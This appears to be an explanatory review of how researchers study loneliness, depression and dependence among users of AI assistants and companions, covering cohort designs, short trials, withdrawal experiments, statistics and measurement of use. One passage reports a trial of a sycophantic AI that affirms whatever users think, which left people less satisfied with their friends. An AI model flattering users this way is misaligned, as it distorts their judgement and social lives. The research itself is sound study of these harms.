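# Following users of AI assistants over years: cohort studies of psychological harm and the loss of participants

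## What a prospective cohort study is and why AI use calls for one

In a prospective cohort study, researchers record people's exposure to something, such as tobacco or a drug, and then follow the same people to see what happens to them. Epidemiologists use this design to study chronic diseases, whose causes may act for decades before anyone falls ill. Psychologists and psychiatrists now apply it to people who use AI systems, because some of the harms they suspect could take months or years of use to appear or to grow large enough to measure. These suspected harms usually include loneliness, depression and dependence, meaning use that a person finds hard to stop and that continues even though it impairs other parts of their life.

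An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. An AI companion is a system designed mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, such as Replika, or one that people use mainly for those purposes. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* defines companionship by the purpose of the conversation: seeking company, expressing feelings or looking for reassurance. By that definition, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe and later for comfort has used it as both an assistant and a companion.

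### Three designs and one invented user

Nora, an invented user, is 29 and uses an AI assistant for a few minutes a day at work. In August her flatmate moves out. By September she is talking to the assistant for an hour most evenings, and by the following March she is lonelier than she used to be.

In a cross-sectional survey, researchers question each person once. If they reach Nora in that second March, they record an hour of use a day and a high loneliness score, but they cannot tell from this whether the use or the loneliness came first. These surveys are cheap and good for measuring how common something is, but Nascimento, Leiva‐Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research*, call them generally unsuitable for conclusions about cause.

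In a randomised trial, researchers assign the exposure at random. Nora might be assigned to a group that chats with an assistant for twenty minutes a day for four weeks, or to a group that goes without. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, including in how many people have had flatmates move out, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference at the end to the assignment. But a four-week trial would miss loneliness that takes a year to build up. Running the trial for years is hard to justify if the investigators suspect harm. As Nascimento and colleagues note, nobody may deliberately make people smoke or become obese to see what follows. A trial that long would also be hard to enforce, since the group without AI would have to avoid it for years.

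In a prospective cohort study, researchers assign nothing. They enrol Nora while she is still a light user and come back every six months. Their file on her might look like this, with loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80:

| When | AI use per day | Loneliness score |
|---|---|---|
| March, year 1 | 10 minutes | 38 |
| September, year 1 | 60 minutes | 39 |
| March, year 2 | 65 minutes | 47 |
| September, year 2 | no reply | no reply |

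Each row is a *wave*, one round of measurement. The minutes of use are the *exposure*, the factor whose effect the researchers want to know. The exposure could also have been what Nora used the assistant for, or which assistant she used. The loneliness score is the *outcome*, the state that the exposure may change. Nora's use rose before her loneliness did, and a single survey could not have shown that order.

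The assistant may not have made Nora lonely, because her flatmate's departure could have affected both her use of it and her loneliness. Such a factor is called a *confounder*, and it can make exposure and outcome move together even when neither affects the other. Random assignment would have dealt with it in the trial, but in the cohort the researchers have to think of asking about flatmates. The empty last row shows *attrition*, the loss of participants between the first wave and a later one. If Nora only changed her email address, the researchers have lost one data point among many. But she may have felt too low to fill in another questionnaire, in which case they have lost the kind of case they were looking for, and the remaining participants will look healthier than the group that enrolled.

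Nascimento and colleagues make it a basic requirement that everyone in a cohort be free of the outcome at the start, so that researchers can count new cases. This works for heart attacks but is hard to apply to loneliness, because almost everyone is a little lonely. In practice, researchers following AI users have to track how far loneliness scores rise or fall.

Few researchers have followed users in this way. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 36 articles on AI dependence. Nineteen reported correlations from a single point in time, one was a longitudinal correlational study and one was an experiment. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes the longitudinal evidence on adolescents as "especially limited".

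### The British doctors

The British Doctors Study is the classic demonstration that following people over time can establish a harm that develops slowly. Case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who do not, had already linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950. In 1951 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill sent a few questions about smoking to doctors in the United Kingdom. Two thirds replied, and the investigators followed the 34,439 men among them until 2001. They chose doctors mainly because doctors have to stay on the medical register to practise, which makes their deaths easy to trace.

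*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports response rates of 94% to 98% for the five later questionnaires. Excluding about 2,900 men, most of whom had moved abroad, the researchers could establish after fifty years whether 99.2% of the men were alive or dead. Men born between 1900 and 1930 who went on smoking cigarettes died on average about ten years younger than men who had never smoked. Among those continuing smokers, 218 died of lung cancer between the ages of 35 and 84, which is 15.9 times the 13.7 deaths expected at the rates of non-smokers.

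The excess of lung cancer among smokers was visible by 1954, within three years, but the full harm of smoking took decades to emerge. The 40-year report, *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 1994), found that smokers' excess mortality was about twice as extreme in the second twenty years as in the first, and concluded that the early results had "substantially underestimated" the danger. Among men in their seventies and eighties, cigarette smokers died at 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers in the 1950s and at 2.83 times the rate in the 1990s. The older smokers of the 1990s had smoked heavily since their youth, unlike most of those in the 1950s.

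Timing also helped the study produce its first result quickly. The continuing smokers born between 1900 and 1930 had typically started at 18 and were typically 36 when the study began, so they had already smoked for nearly two decades. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so hardly anyone who joins a cohort in 2026 will have used such a system for more than four years. AI researchers are therefore closer to the position of someone following smokers from their first few years of cigarettes.

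Zabert, Patino and Ferreira (2025), in *Prospective cohort studies and their contribution to public health end evidence-based medicine*, argue that the doctors' study was persuasive because smoking came before disease, the association was very large, and risk rose with the amount smoked. Cohort studies without such large effects have misled people. Observational studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy strongly protected women against coronary heart disease, but, as Nascimento and colleagues recall, large randomised trials did not find this protection. The earlier result was partly due to inadequate control of confounding.

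### Where AI use differs from smoking

Cigarettes changed slowly during those fifty years, as when low-tar brands arrived, but a company can replace the model behind an AI assistant in a day without changing its name or interface. Diel and colleagues warn that updates may remove harms that researchers identify today and introduce others. A three-year cohort study may therefore average over several products with different effects. The supplier can also cause harm by altering or withdrawing the product, which has no real parallel in tobacco. One of the Reddit users in *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care* regarded ChatGPT as a close friend and wrote that "she is not there anymore" after finding conversations redirected to GPT-5. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described something like bereavement in interviews, according to a study that Diel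 and colleagues summarise.

The outcomes differ too. Doll and his colleagues counted deaths, so if a doctor stopped returning questionnaires, they could still learn of his death from the death certificate and analyse it by the smoking habits he had last reported. Researchers who study loneliness or dependence rely mostly on what participants tell them, so they also lose the outcome when someone stops replying. These answers are also weaker evidence than a death certificate. Researchers have adapted many measures of AI dependence from questionnaires about smartphone or internet addiction, and Diel and colleagues found that nobody had yet checked AI addiction against clinical descriptions or assessments by third parties.

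People's reasons for starting also differ between smoking and AI use. Few of the doctors can have started smoking because they felt the first signs of lung cancer, but people do turn to chatbots because they feel low. Danish high school students in one of the studies under review named bad mood and loneliness among the things that prompted them to use a chatbot for social support. In the doctors' study, illness affected smoking later, when men gave up cigarettes because they had fallen ill. Between the ages of 55 and 64, men who had just stopped died at a slightly higher rate than men who carried on, a difference that Doll and colleagues call spurious and attribute to "reverse causality". With AI use, the same problem is present from the first day, because the states of mind that lead people to start are ones that researchers want to treat as outcomes.

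### Reading the numbers

Studies of AI users mostly report their results as coefficients. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. A *standardised coefficient*, written β, is how many standard deviations the outcome differs by when the predictor differs by one, with the other variables in the model held constant. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, social anxiety at the first wave predicted loneliness at the second with β = 0.198. Students one standard deviation more anxious than average were later about a fifth of a standard deviation lonelier than their earlier loneliness would have suggested.

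An unstandardised coefficient, B, keeps the original units, which often makes the size of an effect easier to judge. In the same study, each extra point of perceived support from chatbots at the second wave was associated with 0.071 points *less* loneliness at the third. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived support, 12.92 points, therefore corresponds to a drop of about 0.9 points on a loneliness questionnaire that runs from 8 to 32, which most people would not notice in themselves.

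A *95% confidence interval* gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. The standard error of that −0.071 was 0.006, which gives an interval of roughly −0.083 to −0.059. Because the interval excludes zero, researchers call the result statistically significant. The interval accounts only for chance in who ended up in the sample. A very large study biased by a confounder or by missing participants can still produce a narrow interval that excludes the true value.

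An *odds ratio* compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily use was associated with 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression, an odds ratio of 1.3. If 20 in 100 people in the comparison group are depressed, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.3 gives 0.325, which corresponds to between 24 and 25 people in 100. An ordinary confounder could produce a ratio of 1.3, whereas it would take an enormously powerful one to produce the sixteenfold excess of lung cancer among smokers.

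The PHQ-9, one of two questionnaires that come up often, measures depression by nine symptoms. People mark how often each one has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, set the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. One trial protocol, *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, cites a 5-point change as clinically important.

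A high score on the questionnaire is not a diagnosis. When Kroenke and colleagues compared the scores of 580 patients with interviews by mental health professionals, 88% of the patients with major depression scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. Yet of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, only 36 had major depression, and about as many had no depressive disorder at all. The questionnaire also covers only the previous two weeks, so if a cohort's waves are six months apart, an episode of depression can begin and end between them without affecting the scores.

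The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how isolated people feel, not how much time they spend alone. The revised version has 20 statements, such as "I lack companionship" and "There are people I can turn to". People rate each from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and researchers reverse the scores of the positive statements. Totals run from 20 to 80, with higher scores for lonelier people. Many studies use a shorter form. *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness* uses an eight-item version, scored from 8 to 32. In *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys*, Hughes, Waite and colleagues (2004) cut the scale to three questions, scored from 3 to 9, and found a correlation of 0.82 with the full scale. They also cite a correlation of 0.73 between people's loneliness scores one year apart. Most lonely people are therefore still lonely a year later, and few others become lonely,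 so there is only a fairly modest amount of change for AI use, or anything else, to explain.

In the fortieth year of the doctors' study, 94% of the surviving men still in the study returned their questionnaire. The existing cohorts of AI users have lost between about half and five sixths of their participants within a year. Can a prospective cohort detect slow harms from AI use when AI products keep changing and distress leads people to use them? And how much does the loss of participants limit what it can detect?

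## What trials lasting a few weeks can and cannot show

Cohort studies are slow, costly and open to confounding, so nobody should run one to answer a question that a four-week randomised trial could settle. The case for following AI users for years rests on the claim that short trials miss slow harms, the ones that take months or years to show. The argument has four premises:

1. Some harms need long exposure.
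2. Some harms are too rare to turn up among the hundreds or few thousands of people in a trial.
3. People in trials use AI because researchers ask them to, usually for a few minutes a day, while the use that causes concern is heavy and chosen.
4. Trials often exclude vulnerable people or protect them.

If all four premises hold, a trial that finds no harm after a month is weak evidence about harm in the third year of use. Only the premise about long exposure concerns trial length, so a two-year trial in which people chatted for ten supervised minutes a day would still not show what heavy, unsupervised use does to someone who is already unwell.

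### Harms that need long exposure

In the trials so far, a month of AI conversation has had little effect on ordinary people's measured mental health. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary how much the model behaved like a friend, the researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its replies in one direction. The replies ranged over five steps from cold and formal to warm and personal, and the warmest included simulated emotions and claims of lived experience. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either their own emotional lives or British policy.

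After four weeks, people who had talked to the warm models and people who had talked to the cold ones had the same emotional health, a score that combines depression, anxiety and wellbeing (difference 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is a precise result for one month but much weaker evidence about a year. A decline of 0.05 standard deviations every four weeks would just fit inside the interval, and over thirteen such periods it would add up to 0.65 standard deviations, a serious harm. Emotional health probably does not decline at a constant rate, but a four-week trial of this size cannot rule out such a decline.

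Two weeks is long enough for a questionnaire to detect a change in loneliness, at least among students who have just arrived somewhere new. Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a much larger experiment from the economic research network CESifo, which tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier.

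When a trial finds no effect on loneliness, the reason is often its small size, not necessarily its short length. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with the AI companion Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. The only difference, a stronger wish for company among the Replika users after one and two weeks, had gone by day 21. But only 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games, and a trial with groups of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or more. It would probably miss an effect a quarter as large, which could still matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

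Long trials are hard to justify when investigators suspect harm, so the longest experiments are likely to be those in which they expect a benefit. For example, Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a Chinese study in which severely lonely college students were less lonely after one, three and five months of talking to Replika.

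### Harms that are too rare

Trials lasting a few weeks will usually miss rare harms. If AI use caused a crisis such as a delusional episode in one user in a thousand each year, a four-week trial with 2,000 people would include about 0.15 cases on average. Kirk and colleagues gave their participants a button for reporting harm during any conversation, and people pressed it only over technical faults, which is the result one would expect whether or not such crises occur.

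Rare harms also barely change a group's average. If three people in every thousand get worse by two standard deviations and everyone else stays the same, the average moves by 0.006 standard deviations, which is too small to detect in any trial of AI use so far.

Many of the worries about loneliness concern small changes in a large number of people. Large, short trials are good at detecting such changes, provided the changes come quickly.

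### Use that researchers assign and ration

In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, the minimum use of Replika is three and a half hours over three weeks. Nora, the invented user who talks to an assistant for an hour most evenings, reaches that total in less than a week.

People who receive an AI companion from a researcher may not care for it much. Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 14 had kept using the app, while 40 of the word-game players had kept playing. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it turned out to be less so. This is decent evidence about the average person who is given a companion app, but poor evidence about people who download Replika because they want a companion, who are the ones whose dependence would worry a clinician.

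A single trial of ChatGPT, run by researchers in collaboration with OpenAI, shows the contrast between assigned and chosen use. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments significantly affected the main outcomes, which were loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. Yet people who chose to talk for longer ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less.

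The researchers randomised the topic and the voice, but participants chose how much extra time to spend talking. The trial's evidence on heavy use is therefore observational, and lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer. The associations were also small, with standardised coefficients of no more than 0.06 in either direction, according to Guingrich and Graziano's review of the trial. They add that everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot show the effects of using ChatGPT compared with not using it.

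Preferences for emotional support did change after five minutes a day. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that, among participants assigned to personal conversations, preference for emotional support from humans fell by 10.3% over the 28 days and preference for support from AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended conversations, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) analyses a 28-day ChatGPT trial of the same design, and its full title adds that AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. Its participants said, for a series of scenarios, whether they would turn to an AI and whether they would turn to a person. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked whom people went to when something went wrong. But if such small, assigned doses can change these intentions, a trial that limits use can still detect some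 effects.

Rationing use in a trial weakens null results much more than positive ones, because heavy, chosen use may have an effect even when light, assigned use has none. If light, assigned use does have an effect, there is more reason to worry about Nora.

### Vulnerable people in trials

Some trials include vulnerable people. Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot, a chatbot built for psychotherapy, on 106 people diagnosed with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in their symptoms. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*, the researchers prompted participants to use Therabot every day for 30 days, then let them use it as they wished for four more weeks, and tested them at four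 and eight weeks. The Chinese Replika study specifically recruited severely lonely students.

Guingrich and Graziano tested directly whether more vulnerable people were affected more. They used mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism to divide their Replika group into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The more vulnerable group did not report a larger effect on their social lives, but with only 31 people in that group, the comparison could have detected only a large difference.

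The claim that trials protect participants is better supported. Kirk and colleagues monitored participants' welfare throughout, debriefed them every week and ended with a long session on the purpose of the research and on relationships with AI. Therabot is a treatment, so its results do not apply to people who confide in a general-purpose assistant.

Trials also select for reliable people. Guingrich and Graziano recruited through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, and took only people with an approval rate of at least 95% on earlier work. They warned participants who did their daily task on fewer than four days a week that they might lose their place. Kirk and colleagues turned away people who failed attention checks. Someone becoming depressed may well fall short of such requirements, so a trial can admit people with a diagnosis and still miss people whose symptoms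 are at their worst.

### Liking falls while wanting grows

Short trials may still help detect slow harms. If dependence takes a year to develop, a precursor may be visible within a month. Kirk and colleagues looked for such a precursor by drawing on addiction research, which distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but in drug addiction and gambling, people can keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less.

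Participants rated the AI after every conversation on scales from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the warm models less engaging over time and the cold ones slowly more so. To measure wanting, the researchers asked people each week how strongly they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations with the AI were over. This "separation distress" rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warmer models. Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the AI.

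At the end of the trial, people who had talked to warm models were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single conversation with one of the models, and a month later its warmth had made no difference to their intentions, so repeated conversations seem to matter. People who discussed their emotional lives came to rely on the AI more than people who discussed policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. A growing effect like this is what one would expect to see at the start of a slow harm.

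The researchers then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency formation. That percentage means little by itself, because about a quarter of participants would show this pattern if wanting and liking each rose or fell independently at random. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the dependency pattern, a figure epidemiologists call the number needed to harm. For people who talked to a warm model about their emotional lives, the number was 11.

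Even this falls well short of dependence. The study measured wanting with a single question about whether it was sad that the conversations were over, and scores rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the model. Some may just have been sorry that an enjoyable, paid study was ending. A behavioural test had mixed results. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. But participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm models as a group than to cold ones.

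The warm models slightly improved mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month, and emotional and social health did not change. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved and the emotion group had not changed, which suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm. However, people were not randomly assigned between the studies, so this last comparison is weak.

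A second precursor concerns users' interactions with other people. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic AI, which affirms whatever users think. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same model, or had no such conversations. The conversations covered topics where uncritical agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

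The sycophantic group were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group at the end of the trial (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as before and felt no less understood by them, which was one of the trial's primary outcomes. People with weaker social networks were no more affected than others on the primary outcomes.

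People who find their friends slightly less satisfying may call them slightly less often, and after two years they may have fewer friends. The three-week trial detected only the first step of this possible slow harm. The increase in preference for AI advice appeared early and then held steady. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether such effects intensify or level off over months or years.

### Taking AI away from people who already use it

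A short trial can study long exposure by recruiting people who have already had it and taking the AI away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The trial took place in the early summer of 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT any messages from other devices.

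Withdrawal can reveal an accumulated effect because many effects last only as long as their cause does. Suppose that years of use have made someone lonelier by *M* + *P* points. *M* is the part that continuing use keeps up, for instance because asking ChatGPT for a recipe takes the place of a call to a parent. *P* is the part that would remain after stopping, for instance because friends have drifted away. If this person stops for two weeks, their loneliness changes by

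−*rM* + *W*

where *r* is the share of *M* that fades in two weeks and *W* is whatever the act of stopping does by itself. A trial that gives AI to new users has to wait for *M* to build up. A withdrawal trial only has to wait for it to fade. Some participants could bring up to three and a half years of exposure to a study that lasted five weeks.

During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the abstaining group than in the control group. That would be one point on a questionnaire where scores typically differ from the average by about ten points. Abstainers also saw more people in person and felt better supported, and the difference in daily social contacts widened over time. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. Abstainers worked as many hours as the control group, and their mood and general wellbeing did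 not change significantly.

This result is the strongest reply to sceptics of short trials because loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while daily time spent with AI made no difference to the drop. An effect that builds up over years would produce roughly this pattern. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of these people, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial therefore found a possible social harm of ordinary assistant use that research on AI companions would have missed.

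The pattern has other explanations. People chose when to open an account, and those who joined in 2023 may differ from those who joined in 2025 in how easily they find company for a free evening. If use gradually adds to loneliness, heavy daily users should also have gained more from stopping than light users, but they did not. However, daily use was self-reported, which may have obscured a real relationship.

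The follow-up results are also puzzling. Two weeks after the trial, when people were free to use AI again, the former abstainers were still less lonely than the controls, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less than the controls, but the usage data that some of them shared showed no significant difference. If current AI use sustains loneliness, resuming it should have brought some of the loneliness back. Perhaps two weeks of seeing more people had started lasting habits, or perhaps completing a demanding two-week challenge made people feel better about their lives. Participants knew which group they were in, and the former abstainers also reported feeling more competent.

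Unequal dropout adds to the uncertainty. In the abstaining group, 85.9% completed the survey at the end of the intervention, compared with 74.3% of the controls. Unequal payment probably explains much of this gap. Everyone could earn $22.25 for the surveys, but abstainers received another $80 if they kept to the rules, while controls received $5.71. Dropout was less of a problem in other short trials. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who had at least one conversation, and retention did not differ between groups.

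The bias could run in either direction. If the 82 controls who left were lonelier than those who stayed, the remaining controls looked too healthy and the trial understated the effect. If they left because they had become busy with friends, the trial overstated it. Assuming that dropout from the abstaining group caused no bias, a rough calculation shows that dropout among the controls could explain the whole result only if loneliness fell by almost 0.4 standard deviations more in those who left than in those who stayed, which is a large difference. But a difference of about 0.04 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant, because the confidence interval runs from roughly −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after correcting statistically for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who left.

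Even if nobody dropped out, a withdrawal trial would leave three things unknown. One is lasting damage, since *P* does not appear in the expression above. Richard Doll would have learned almost nothing about lung cancer by having smokers give up cigarettes for two weeks. If someone had lost friends or become less practised at asking for help through years of relying on AI, two weeks without it would not reverse either loss, and the trial would show a small effect or none.

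The act of stopping may also distort the result more in some trials than in others. In Zhao and colleagues' sample, *W* may have been slightly helpful, because people were earning money and meeting a challenge. For someone attached to an AI companion, stopping could be very unpleasant, as it was for the Soulmate users who lost theirs. A two-week trial on such people might find that they became lonelier without their companion. That could mean that the companion had been good for them or that they had become dependent on it, and the loneliness score alone would not show which.

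Finally, short trials cannot show what happens to people who will not stop. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and accepted only those willing to give up AI for $40 a week. If dependence means use that a person finds hard to stop, this requirement excludes many dependent users. Among the abstainers who finished, 19% broke the rules at some point or admitted to using an AI assistant, and they may be the most important people to study further.

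### Which slow harms show early signs

Short trials can study loneliness better than other slow harms. Loneliness changes within two weeks, and taking the assistant away from long-term users offers a way to study the effects of several years' use. Zhao and colleagues found a small effect in a single trial, which needs to be repeated with equal pay for both groups. Short trials can also detect early signs that people are gradually turning from others to AI for support, in what they say they would do and how satisfied they are with their friends. No short trial has yet followed this change far enough to observe anyone losing a friend.

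Attachment seems to come before dependence. In a five-week trial in 2024, researchers asked 89 people to use one of four AI assistants for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Attachment rose in the group with assigned use, but self-reported dependency did not rise in either group. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) explains that this result led the researchers to go back to the participants a year later. A trial of a few weeks cannot show whether attachment in the first month turns into use that people cannot stop, because that requires studying the same people at two distant times.

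Short trials can show even less about depression. Apart from the slight disadvantage of emotional topics, the trials in the general population show no sign of it. But their confidence intervals don't rule out a slow decline, and nobody has found an early marker that could be measured in its place. Short trials cannot show rare crises, damage that outlasts the use, or harm to people who refuse to stop. To study these, researchers have to spend a long time following people who choose their own AI use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion platform Character.AI twice, on average 362.5 days apart, and 439 of the original 1,182 returned for the second survey.

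## Measuring exposure: how much AI a person uses, for what, and which system

Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill could measure exposure to smoking with a few questions because one cigarette is much like another. Hours with an AI assistant vary far more. A person may spend an hour fixing spreadsheets or talking about a divorce, and two assistants may respond quite differently to the same confession. Before researchers can connect AI use with loneliness two years later, they have to define use and then measure it in people who mostly don't track how much they use AI.

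### Six kinds of exposure

When Nora went from ten minutes a day to an hour, several other things changed too:

| Exposure | March, year 1 | September, year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes a day | 60 minutes a day |
| Frequency | Working days | Working days and most evenings |
| Purpose | Emails and spreadsheets | Mostly company |
| Self-disclosure | None | Her flatmate, her worries about money |
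| Time since first use | 12 months | 18 months |
| Behaviour of the system | Short, factual replies | Longer, warmer replies from a newer model |

If researchers record only the minutes, they will attribute any later rise in loneliness to the minutes.

Different kinds of exposure can have opposite associations with the same outcome. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters. People who used it more intensively reported higher well-being. People who gave companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being (β = −0.48), and this association was stronger among those who used the chatbots intensively or shared a lot of personal information with them. A single survey can't establish cause, but if the researchers had asked only about the amount of use, they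 would have found only the positive association and missed the lower well-being among people seeking companionship, the group clinicians worry about.

Purpose is hard to measure, though. In the same survey, 11.8% of people chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 people who donated their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. These figures are compatible, since a main purpose is a much stricter test than a single conversation. But the size of the exposed group depends heavily on the question, and *Living with AI Companions* changed its question about purpose between waves.

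Asking participants what they use an AI system for is more reliable than inferring it from the product's name. In *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), 74.9% of 467 British and American adults who talked to AI socially named a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, while only 19.7% named a dedicated companion app. A cohort study that classed everyone who used a general-purpose system as an assistant user would put most of these people in the wrong group.

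### Seven purposes in a Japanese cohort

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults over six months. It distinguished between using ChatGPT for conversation, asking questions, seeking advice, generating sentences, programming, organising data and translation. The researchers fitted a latent change model, which estimates where people start and how much they change, to several variables together. This let them compare associations at a single point in time with those over the six months. They also tested whether ChatGPT use was linked to well-being through loneliness.

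At a single point in time, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice tended to be lonelier, and their loneliness was in turn linked to lower well-being. Over six months, this indirect association disappeared. The researchers suggest that the effects of social uses may be short-term. The same pattern would appear if lonely people asked for more advice and the advice had no effect. Six months is also a short time to detect a change in loneliness, because people's scores are quite stable from year to year.

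Results for task-oriented uses were mixed. People who used ChatGPT to organise data had higher well-being at a single point in time, regardless of loneliness. Programming was associated with a decline in well-being over the six months, and loneliness did not account for it. The programming result could be due to chance. If none of the seven purposes had any effect, independent tests of all seven at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result. People who program with ChatGPT may also have had other reasons to feel worse that year.

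The study's abstract gives no retention rate, so it is unclear whether 3,533 is the number of people who enrolled or the number who stayed to the end. The categories are also debatable, because the researchers treat asking questions as a socially oriented use, although a question can be about something impersonal, such as a train timetable. Even so, an overall measure of ChatGPT use would have combined organising data with seeking advice, and their opposite associations could have cancelled out.

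### Asking people and watching them

Most researchers measure use by asking participants about it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined studies that had both asked people about their use of digital media, mainly phones and social media, and logged it. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation between reports and logs was 0.38 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.42). The average report came within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23. Scores on questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use (0.25), though these questionnaires are meant to measure loss of control more than hours.

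The evidence on AI is thinner but points the same way. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked 52 people to rank eight ways of using AI for personal questions by frequency, then analysed 140,834 messages from their ChatGPT or Claude histories. Only 12 people correctly named their most frequent use, when guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked "Decide what I should do" fourth, but it came first in their histories. Some of this error may come from the categories, since that one is similar to "Help me think through possible options or next steps".

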